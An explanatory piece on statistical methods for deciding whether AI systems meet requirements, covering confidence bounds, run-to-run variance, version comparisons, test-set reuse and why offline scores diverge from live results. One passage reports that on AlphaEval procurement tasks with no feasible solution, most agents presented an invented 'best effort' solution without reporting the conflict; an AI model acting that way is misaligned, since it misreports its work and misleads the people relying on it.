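The index comes from manufacturing, where it has a different meaning. According to NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a factory calculates it by dividing the distance from the average product to the specification limit by three standard deviations of the individual products. For a machine that cuts rods to length, the index compares the variation between rods with what the customer will accept. If a process is centred between two limits, an index of 1.00 means that 2,700 products in a million fall outside them, and an index of 1.33 means that 64 in a million do.

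Measuring more rods gives the factory a more precise index but not, on average, a higher one, because the rods still vary as much as before. For an index of 1.33, NIST's approximate formula gives a 95% interval of 1.13 to 1.53 with 100 rods and 1.27 to 1.39 with 1,000.

Albertini and colleagues instead divide by the margin of error of the average, which shrinks as the test grows. For a success rate, their index is approximately

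(p̂ − limit) × √n / (1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)))

Four times as many test cases therefore double the index of a system whose score stays the same. For a classifier that scores 92% against a limit of 90%:

| Test cases | Index | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.84 | Unacceptable |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | Above the minimum |
| 3,000 | 2.06 | Excellent |
| 10,000 | 3.76 | Excellent |

The classifier is equally good in every row, and only the strength of the evidence changes. A system that scored 90.1% would also be rated "excellent" with about 1.4 million test cases, far fewer than the 109 million transactions in the fraud data. The cargo system's narrow safety margin, which Albertini and colleagues describe as a sign of the model's "instability", mainly reflects the small number of images. At the same success rate, with 350 right out of 420, the index would be about 3.7.

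The index is above 1 exactly when the lower bound is above the limit, so both give the same pass or fail verdict. An index of 2 means that the score is about four standard errors above the limit. This is strong evidence that the system meets its requirement, but not that it exceeds it by a useful amount.

The index can still be useful in reports. A product may have requirements for recall, false alarms and response time, with different units and a mix of minimums and maximums. The index puts them all on one scale, where 1 always marks the point at which the evidence is sufficient, so a manager can see which requirement is closest to failing. Calculating it requires a written limit and an interval, which most of the teams in the interview studies did not mention having. It also leaves less room for an engineer's feeling about a score, a benefit that Albertini and colleagues emphasize.

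A team that adopts the index should calculate the bound from the risk it has agreed to accept, using the exact or Wilson method for simple rates. With one-sided exact bounds, the index is 0.87 for the insurer's classifier and 1.08 for the cargo system. It should also print the number of test cases next to the index, drop the "excellent" band, and compare two systems' indices only if their tests were the same size.

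### Stating the verdict

Testing laboratories have long had to give pass or fail verdicts on uncertain measurements, and their rules transfer well to AI systems. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the international association for laboratory accreditation, explains what the standard for these laboratories requires. The laboratory and its customer must agree on a decision rule, which sets out how the verdict will allow for uncertainty. ILAC expects them to agree before anyone takes a measurement. The report must then identify the results the verdict covers, the specification they met or missed, and the rule.

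ILAC calls the distance between the specification limit and the actual pass mark a guard band. Anti-doping laboratories use one so that a result slightly over the permitted level does not count as a violation. ILAC calls deciding without a guard band "shared risk", because a product that measures exactly at the limit passes even though it may have a 50% chance of being outside the limit. The common practice of releasing any AI system that scores at least 90% also uses no guard band.

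A guard band on both sides of the limit gives four possible verdicts. For the insurer's 500 claims, with a limit of 90% and a 5% risk on each side, they would be:

| Right answers | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 462 or more | Pass |
| 450 to 461 | Conditional pass |
| 439 to 449 | Conditional fail |
| 438 or fewer | Fail |

The classifier, with 460, would get a conditional pass. This is more informative than a plain fail, because the results don't show that the classifier is below 90% either. But people may well read "conditional pass" as permission to release, and a classifier exactly at the limit would get a pass or a conditional pass 54% of the time. It is safer to call the two middle bands "undecided" and to write down before the test what an undecided result will lead to. The insurer might improve the classifier, pay for a larger test on fresh claims, or let handlers check its decisions in the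 meantime.

A full statement of the verdict could then read:

> **The verdict is undecided, so the classifier should not be released without review by handlers.** The requirement is that it be right on more than 90% of car and home claims, in the proportions received over a year, with a 5% risk of releasing a classifier that does not meet this. The test of version 3 used 500 claims drawn at random from last year's files and kept out of training, and a panel of senior handlers judged the decisions. The classifier got 460 right (92.0%), which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 89.7% by the exact method. A classifier that was right on exactly 90% of claims would do at least this well in about 8% of such tests. Under the rule agreed before the test, 462 or more right is a pass, 438 or fewer is a fail, and anything in between is undecided. The verdict does not cover travel claims or any later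 version of the classifier.

A requirement with separate limits for car and home claims needs a count and a bound for each. If an LLM judge marked most of the outputs, the bound must be calculated from the corrected estimate, and the statement should include how many outputs people marked.

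## Repeated runs, new versions and reused test sets

The calculations so far suit a system that always gives the same output for the same input, and a test set that the team uses once, on one version. The insurer's classifier nearly meets these conditions, but its letter-writing assistant does not. The assistant can answer a letter correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Its developers also edit the prompt every few weeks and want to test each edit on letters that handlers have already judged.

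### How much scores vary between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, running each of 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 task attempts in all. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was often about 1.5 points. At that level, a second run of an unchanged agent would score at least two points higher than the first about one time in six.

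*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that published improvements are often only two or three points. It advises teams to measure how much their own system's scores vary, since the figures for one benchmark may not apply elsewhere.

Results on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. The software started from the same state each time.

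Setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words, to zero does not remove all variation between runs, because small rounding differences in parallel computing still change some outputs. Bjarnason and colleagues found at least as much variation at zero as at the normal settings, and one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at zero. A team that tests at temperature zero but releases at another setting is therefore testing a different system from the one it releases.

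### Why 500 runs are not 500 cases

Suppose the team runs an agent five times on each of 100 tasks, and it succeeds in 400 of the 500 runs. The score is 80%, but its uncertainty has two sources. Some tasks are harder than others, so another 100 tasks would give a different score. The agent's results also vary on the same task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two:

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nK)

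B is the variance in true success rates between tasks, W is the average variance between runs of the same task, n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs of each task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term.

The within-task correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), measures how alike the runs of one task are. If ρ is 0.5, then by the earlier formula for near-duplicates, the 500 runs carry about as much information as 167 independent cases. The variance is three times what it would be for 500 independent cases. Statisticians call this factor the design effect.

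| Test, with a score of 80% and ρ = 0.5 | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | ±7.8 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | ±6.1 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | ±5.5 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | ±3.5 points |

A team that treated its five runs of 100 tasks as 500 separate cases would wrongly report the margin in the last row. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task first and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. The same applies to other groups of related cases. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as a separate case.

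A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times per question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. One of the paper's formulas for the standard error mistakenly treats all runs as independent, although a later formula correctly separates the two sources of variance.

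Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the later formula that a team with a fixed number of runs should spread them over as many tasks as possible. If B is five times W, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over ten. Repeated runs make more sense when the team has no more tasks, or when writing a task costs much more than running it and marking the result.

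### Success on every run

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row if the attempts are independent (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). Attempts on eight letters drawn at random from different customers would be independent, but eight runs on the same letter usually would not be.

Two agents that both average 90% can differ in how often they succeed on every run of a task. Suppose each task is run eight times. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would succeed in all eight runs on 43% of tasks. That figure would be 90% for an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth.

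The metric pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all m. For a task solved in eight of ten runs, with k = 5, this is 56/252, or 22%. Averaging these estimates over all tasks gives the estimate of pass^k.

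Real agents fall between the two extremes. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested succeeded in 63.5% of runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 10% of tasks five times in a row. It actually did so for 49.1% of tasks, because it solved many tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

Whether a requirement should include pass^k depends on how the system will be used. It matters if customers will notice that two identical claims got different answers, or if a nightly job must work every night. If the system processes each letter only once, the average success rate describes what customers experience.

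*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The paper measures outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

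Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score also covers robustness, such as coping with reworded instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably. The τ-bench result comes from only 26 tasks, because they left out 24 of the original 50 that earlier work had found to contain errors. They also used only one agent design per benchmark, and another design might be more consistent.

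### What NIST recommends

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide for organizations that run automated benchmark tests. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period closed on 31 March.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind the reliability study, argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment says that an average can't show whether an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks or on different tasks each time, and that a team can work around only the first kind of failure. The comment used an earlier version of the study, with 14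 models. The later version adds a model and corrects an error in the consistency calculation.

The group is right that a single run cannot measure consistency, but requiring teams to repeat every task would waste effort when they need only average performance and have plenty of tasks. Failures that vary between runs are sometimes easier to deal with than failures that occur every time. If a system has an independent 90% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly on each run, the majority answer from three runs is right 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help with a question the system always gets wrong. It is also harder to use for written letters, and unsuitable for actions that a system must not repeat, such as payments.

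NIST's other guide, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on all questions of that kind. Only variation between runs makes benchmark accuracy uncertain. In the example of 100 tasks with five runs each, the margin of error would be ±2.5 points for benchmark accuracy and ±6.1 for generalized accuracy. A release decision is about future inputs, so the wider margin applies.

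Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model. The simplest version treats the log-odds of a right answer as the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. They fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages and often had narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

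The statistical models also separate variation between runs from variation between tasks. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on a given table question varied less from run to run than results on a given logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. The narrower intervals from the statistical models depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of task difficulties. For a single release decision with enough tasks, averaging each task's runs is simpler and still valid.

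### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the insurer's developers produce version 4 of the claims classifier and run it on the 500 claims that version 3 has already processed:

| | Version 4 right | Version 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 right | 445 | 15 |
| Version 3 wrong | 25 | 15 |

The score has risen from 460 (92%) to 470 (94%). Version 4 corrects 25 mistakes and makes 15 new ones. On the other 460 claims, both versions were right or both were wrong, so those claims don't help determine which version is better.

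McNemar's test uses only the 40 claims on which the results differ. If the two versions were equally good, each of these claims would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. Forty tosses give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15, in either direction, about 15% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.15, which is weak evidence of an improvement. With 40 changed results, version 4 would need at least 27 fixes to bring the p-value below 0.05.

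Even a small test can be convincing if a new method fixes many more cases than it breaks. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an illustration in which a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

Testing both versions on the same cases, called a paired comparison, is more precise because a hard set of claims lowers both scores. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −0.5 to +4.5 points. If the two scores had come from different sets of 500 claims, the interval would have run from about −1.2 to +5.2. The team would need about 1,570 shared claims, or about 2,550 separate claims for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size with the same rates of fixes and breaks.

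Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single score, because pairing already removes much of the variation between tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that most of the remaining variation usually came from models giving different answers when asked the same question again. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect was about 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

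A team can also save money by labelling only the cases on which two versions disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) observes that a case on which both give the same answer contributes nothing to the difference in their error rates, whatever the right answer is. The insurer could run both classifiers on 10,000 unlabelled claims. If they disagreed on 800, handlers would need to judge only those, for €2,400 instead of €30,000. The team would then know the difference in accuracy to within about half a percentage point, but not how accurate either version is. The method suits classifiers better than letter-writing assistants, because two versions of an assistant will word almost every reply differently.

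The more versions a team compares, the more likely it is that one will appear best by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and concludes that claims about their ranking are justified only if the analysis pairs the models' results on each question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

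### When the new version only has to be no worse

Sometimes a team builds a new version to reduce cost or increase speed, and only needs to show that it is not much worse than the old one. A p-value above 0.05 does not show this. Suppose a cheaper classifier correctly labels 18 claims that the old one got wrong, but mislabels 20 that the old one got right. McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but the one-sided 95% lower bound on the change in accuracy is −2.4 points, so the cheaper version could be noticeably worse.

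A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new version is worse than the old one by more than a margin the team chose beforehand. The new version passes only if the lower confidence bound on the change rules out a drop as large as the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a form of the test for grouped cases, such as several records from one patient.

The insurer can set the margin from its costs. With the costs used earlier, each percentage point of accuracy is worth €0.40 per claim. If the cheaper classifier saves €0.40 per claim in running costs, losing one point would cancel the saving, so the margin should be at most one point. The classifier fails with this margin. If it were exactly as accurate as the old one, the team would need about 4,700 shared claims for an 80% chance of showing that it is within the margin.

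*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) shows how much the choice of rule matters. In its example, a new version is truly 20 points worse, the tolerated loss is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points:

| Release the new version if... | Chance of releasing it |
|---|---|
| the measured loss is within the tolerance | 7% |
| the test does not prove that the loss exceeds the tolerance | 56% |
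| the test proves that the loss is within the tolerance | 0.08% |

The middle rule is the lenient test described earlier, applied to a change of version.

Strict rules also block useful updates. In *BRIDGE* (2026), whose tests included a clinical evaluation, a cautious acceptance rule let through between 34% and 80% as many worthwhile updates as a naive rule did, depending on the dataset.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If each of ten successive versions may be one point worse than the last, the tenth could be ten points worse than the original without any version failing its test. The team should therefore also keep the original specification limit and periodically compare new versions with a fixed earlier one.

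### When a provider changes the model

A team that uses a language model through a vendor's interface can get a new version without asking for one. The vendor may replace the model, or run the same model more cheaply by storing its numbers with fewer digits. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided McNemar's test to check whether storing numbers with fewer digits had made a model worse.

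In the first check, rerunning the same model changed whether its answer was marked correct on 1.3% of about 25,000 questions, and using different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. These changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to detect a worse model. The test should be whether significantly more answers got worse than got better.

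One cost-saving setting lowered a small model's accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value below 0.0001. Kübler and colleagues also say the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3%, but the evidence for that is weaker. On a larger model, about 850 answers changed, roughly 450 of them for the worse, which gave a p-value of 0.025. That was one of 17 comparisons, so a p-value that low could easily arise among them by chance.

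The insurer could run the same 500 judged letters through its assistant every week, have the new replies marked in the same way, and compare the marks with stored results. At a 5% significance level, 52 checks a year would raise two or three false alarms even if nothing changed. A 0.1% level would reduce the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%. But at that level, if 8% of marks normally change between runs, a drop would have to be about five points for the weekly check to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting smaller drops as reliably would require more letters or combining results over several weeks.

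*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) suggests first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. If the test reports a difference between them, the test is faulty. When a vendor announces a change in advance, the team can run a non-inferiority test before switching.

### How a reused test set wears out

Version 4 got 470 of the 500 claims right, more than the 462 needed to pass the insurer's 90% requirement. But version 3 had failed the test on the same 500 claims, and the developers may have studied its mistakes. A classifier that has learned to handle those claims can score 94% on them and lower on new ones.

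Reusing a test set makes a mistaken pass more likely, even if nobody looks at the claims. A classifier whose true accuracy is exactly 90% has about a 4% chance of passing. If the team tested 20 such classifiers and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is more than 50%. Real versions share many mistakes, which lowers that chance, but it still grows with every attempt.

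It grows faster when each version builds on the results of the last. Suppose a developer makes a change that brings no real improvement but alters the marks on 20 of the 500 claims. The new version will score higher about 41% of the time, by an average of four claims. A developer who keeps only the changes that raise the score will gradually fit the classifier to the test. Keeping three such changes could raise the score from 90% to about 92% while the true rate stays at 90%.

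*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system for controlling the errors that come from reusing a test set. The team writes a release condition, such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one", and sets an error tolerance, an allowed risk and the number of versions it expects to test. The system calculates how many test cases it needs, then passes or fails each version. After the planned number of tests, the team has to supply a new test set, and the developers can use the old one for their own work.

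The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a score can stray from the true rate, whatever that rate is. For a tolerance ε and an allowed risk δ, the number of cases is

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives about 4,600 cases for one version. If the team tests 32 versions that it chose in advance, it divides the 5% risk by 32 and needs about 8,900 cases.

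If developers learn each result before building the next version, the team has to allow for every version they might have built. Two possible results at each of 32 steps give 2³², or about 4 billion, possible histories. Dividing the risk by that number sounds hopeless, but n depends only on its logarithm:

| Versions tested | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One | 4,600 |
| 32, all fixed in advance | 8,900 |
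| 32, each possibly depending on earlier results | 32,000 |

Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided form of the inequality, which gives slightly lower figures. Testing each of the 32 versions on a completely new test set, with the same overall guarantee, would take about 286,000 cases.

These figures are cautious because they hold for any true rate, even if developers deliberately try to beat the test. For a single classifier with an accuracy of about 90%, the ordinary normal formula requires about 860 cases for a margin of two points. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, but they assumed two seconds per label. At three minutes a claim, judging 32,000 claims would take the insurer's handlers 1,600 hours and cost €96,000. For some release conditions, Renggli and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 100, partly because successive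 versions usually agree on most cases.

### Fresh cases, limited feedback and hidden data

The guarantee for 32,000 cases holds only if developers learn nothing from the test except whether each version passed. If they see the exact score or read the failures, the calculation no longer holds. But developers need to study failures to improve a system, so the team should give them a separate development set for that.

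Telling developers even less makes the test set last longer. In one mode of ease.ml/ci, the system sends results only to someone outside the development team, so 8,900 cases are enough for 32 versions. Another mode reports each result to the developers but retires the test set once a version passes. Until then, the developers know only that every earlier version failed. Since only one such history is possible at each step, 8,900 cases are enough here too.

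Fresh cases are the most reliable remedy, and the team can reduce the work of judging them by checking only the claims on which two versions disagree. It can also stop a test early when the answer is clear. Stopping as soon as an ordinary p-value falls below 0.05 increases the risk of a false pass, so the team needs a sequential test, which sets stricter limits to allow for repeated looks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) simulated a rule that releases a new model only if it is at least two points better than the current one. On average, its sequential method used 63% of the cases a fixed-size test needed.

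Evaluators can also keep test data where developers cannot reach it. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that runs submitted models on data their developers have never seen. Organizations can also offer their own data and tasks, although NIST will accept only a few at first. The programme began with results from one model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST plans to publish scores with measures of uncertainty.

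Keeping test data hidden prevents developers from training a model on it, but they still get some feedback from published scores if they can submit repeatedly. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that results on these few tasks "should not be expected to be similar" on new data and tasks. For a release decision, the insurer would do better to keep a hidden test set of its own claims. A group outside the development team could hold the judged claims, run each new version and report only whether it passed.

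## Why a system that passes offline can fail in use

Even a hidden test set can only show how well a system handles inputs like those in the set, marked to the same standard and processed by the same software. A system can be correct less often in use than in offline tests for five reasons, and testing more cases of the same kind helps with only one of them.

| Cause | How it shows | Would more test cases help? |
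|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The live rate is within the range that chance allows | Yes |
| A different mix of inputs | The share of each kind of input has changed, but accuracy on each kind has not | No, but the team can reweight the old results |
| A changed relation between inputs and right answers | Accuracy falls on newly judged cases of a familiar kind | No, the team needs recent cases with new labels |
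| A metric that does not track the outcome | The score holds up, but costs or complaints do not improve | No |
| Faults in the surrounding system or in how people use it | The model's own outputs are right, but the final result is wrong | No |

### Chance and a changed mix

Suppose the insurer released the classifier that scored 92% on 500 claims. Handlers later judge a random sample of 1,000 of its live decisions and find 86% of them right.

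| | Share of test | Accuracy in test | Share in use | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car claims | 80% | 95% | 60% | 94% |
| Home claims | 20% | 80% | 40% | 74% |
| All claims | | 92% | | 86% |

To find the effect of the mix, the team reweights the old scores by the new shares:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%

The changed mix therefore explains three of the six lost points. The other three come from lower accuracy within each kind of claim (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3).

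Those last three points may be due to chance. Their 95% margin is ±4.0 points, mainly because the test had only 100 home claims. With 1,000 home claims in the test and the same 80% accuracy, the margin would have been ±2.6 points, and the team could have concluded that something besides the mix had changed.

Teams should also expect measured accuracy to drop slightly after release even when nothing has changed, because they release only the systems that pass, and some pass partly by luck. A classifier that is right 92% of the time scores about 93.2% on average when it passes the insurer's test, so its accuracy will seem to fall by more than a percentage point in use.

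Some metrics, such as the share of flags that are right, need more care when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of doubtful claims and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 100 claims in 1,000 are doubtful, it raises 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 64% of its flags are right. If only 40 in 1,000 are doubtful, it raises 32 correct flags and 48 false ones, and the share that are right falls to 40%, even though the classifier treats each kind of claim as before. To predict the new share, the team has to reweight the numbers of correct and false flags and then divide, because reweighting the old 64% would give the wrong answer.

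The mix can matter even more for agents that do several kinds of work. For their benchmark, AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues collected 94 tasks from seven companies and ran them on 14 combinations of a language model and an agent product, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. The models were current in early 2026. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, averaged 64.41 out of 100:

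| Kind of work | Tasks | Best combination overall | Range over all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 11 | 35.9 | 20.2 to 38.9 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 70.4 | 38.6 to 70.4 |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | 83.4 | 30.9 to 88.1 |
| Software engineering | 11 | 71.0 | 42.0 to 71.0 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | 50.1 | 27.9 to 50.1 |
| Technology research | 11 | 75.8 | 48.4 to 76.4 |

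The average gives each kind of work equal weight, which few companies would do. The best combination would score about 77 for a company that divides its work equally between procurement and finance, but 43 for one that divides it equally between human resources and healthcare.

The 64.41 measures how hard AlphaEval's tasks were for these agents. Lu and colleagues treat it as evidence of a large gap between research benchmarks and production, but AlphaEval is also an offline test and has no live outcomes to compare with, so the score can't establish how far offline scores overstate correctness in use. The score is also less precise than its published 95% interval of ±1.83 points suggests, because that interval is just one standard deviation of three runs. A standard calculation gives about ±4.5 points, which is more than the lead over the same model in two other products.

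### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

Reweighting assumes that accuracy within each stratum has stayed the same. In the insurer's example it may have fallen, and a team that only reweighted its old results would have reported 89% accuracy when live accuracy was 86%.

One possible reason is that the mix of claims within a stratum has changed. Home claims might now include more floods, which the classifier handles badly. Splitting home claims into floods and other damage would make reweighting work again, if the old test included enough floods.

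The right answer may also have changed. Suppose the insurer rewrites its policy and reverses the right decision for 5% of home claims. If the classifier used to be right on 80% of those claims, it is now right on only 20%, and its accuracy on all home claims falls to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%. Comparing the mix of old and new claims would not reveal this, because the claims look the same. Running the old test again would still give 80%, because its labels follow the old policy. To detect the drop, the team has to check the classifier's decisions on recent claims against the new policy.

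For written work, the right answer can change simply because people expect more. Several companies that supplied tasks for AlphaEval raised their standards during the project as agents improved.

The test may also omit some kinds of input. When an AlphaEval procurement problem had no feasible solution, most agent responses gave an invented "best effort" solution without reporting the conflict. A test made only of solvable problems would not reveal that fault, and reweighting could not correct for it.

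### Equal scores, different models

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its starting values. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained several versions of models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only choices like these. The versions did equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data, but they differed on stress tests. These tests use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. They might compare subgroups, add noise to images, or make a small edit that should not affect the answer.

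Many models fit the training data and pass the ordinary test equally well, so training picks one more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

Underspecified models can fail in different ways even when their training differed only in the random numbers used. A flaw in the data, by contrast, can mislead every version in the same way. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and any model trained to score well on those photographs would tend to learn the same shortcut.

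The insurer's classifier may therefore behave differently on unfamiliar claims after retraining, even if it still scores 92%. The team should run its stress tests on the exact version it plans to release. Even then, a good result on one stress test is limited evidence, because a model can do well on unfamiliar data by accident (*Predicting is not Understanding*, 2022).

These experiments show that models that perform equally well in offline tests can behave differently under conditions they might meet in deployment. The experiments used test sets built for this purpose, so they do not show how often released systems fail for this reason.

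### When the score misses the outcome

*150 successful machine learning models* (2019), by Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, describes lessons from about 150 models at Booking.com, the travel website. The company measures a model's value in randomized trials on live users, with outcomes such as completed bookings. According to a summary of the paper, a better model did not necessarily bring more business.

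The figure usually cited for this comes from *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, but it is based on far fewer than 150 models. Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports a correlation of −0.1 between offline improvement and business improvement, from a comparison covering 23 classifiers and rankers. It counts 46 pairs of models, but an extract from the paper in Motohashi's *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019) seems to refer to 46 models, which would make 23 pairs. With 23 pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.49 to 0.33, so a moderate positive relation is still possible.

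The comparison was also a hard test for offline metrics because each new model was compared with one that had already proved its value in a trial. This excluded the large gains that come from replacing a poor system. The result is good evidence that a small offline gain does not guarantee a business gain, but it does little to show that offline scores are useless.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several explanations. A product may have little value left to gain, or customers may find very accurate predictions unsettling. Two good models also agree on most cases. If the current model is right 80% of the time, and a new one corrects half of its mistakes but makes new ones on 5% of cases, the two differ on only 15% of cases.

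Their clearest example is a model trained to get clicks, which learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare, but then had too many similar choices and booked less often. The offline metric measured clicks correctly, and a larger offline test would have measured them more precisely but still missed the drop in bookings.

*Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes testing location search offline on about 7 million held-out examples from one week, so many that sampling error hardly mattered. The two offline metrics usually moved in opposite directions, because searching a larger area finds more of the homes that guests later book but also includes less relevant ones. Airbnb therefore relied mainly on a live experiment to decide on a full release, and required it to show a significant increase in guests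 who booked and did not cancel.

A low score can be misleading too. In one AlphaEval task, the agent chooses six of 24 applicants for an internship and is scored on how well its choices match the company's actual interview decisions. If the company also interviewed six, choosing at random would score 25 on average. No combination averaged more than 39 on the human-resources tasks. The agents may judge applicants badly, but the company's choices may also be hard to predict, and the score doesn't measure whether the applicants the agents chose would have done well.

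### Faults around the model

A team may test a model in one set-up and release it in another. On AlphaEval, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code but 53.45 in Codex, a rival agent product. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. Because scores can differ this much between set-ups, the insurer should test the whole assistant, including its prompt, document search and tools, rather than rely on a score for the underlying model.

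Some agents also produced reasonable analyses in a format that the next program could not use. A handler reading the text might mark the analysis correct, even though the product as a whole would fail.

Offline tests usually don't measure speed, so it is easy to overlook. In an experiment, Booking.com found that increasing response time by about 30% reduced conversion, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5%. A more accurate but slower model could therefore lose business.

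To look for such faults, the team can run live cases that went wrong through the tested version and have handlers judge the outputs. If the outputs are right, the fault probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in a missing document or a handler who sent the wrong draft. Because the assistant's answers vary between runs, the team should also check the original logged output.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case from medicine involves several of these causes. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

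Researchers usually score such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalizations. About 7% of those involved sepsis, which is enough cases that sampling error would account for only about 0.01 in either direction.

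Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have made it seem more accurate than it was, since doctors often order them once they already suspect an infection.

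The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites published results for the model ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

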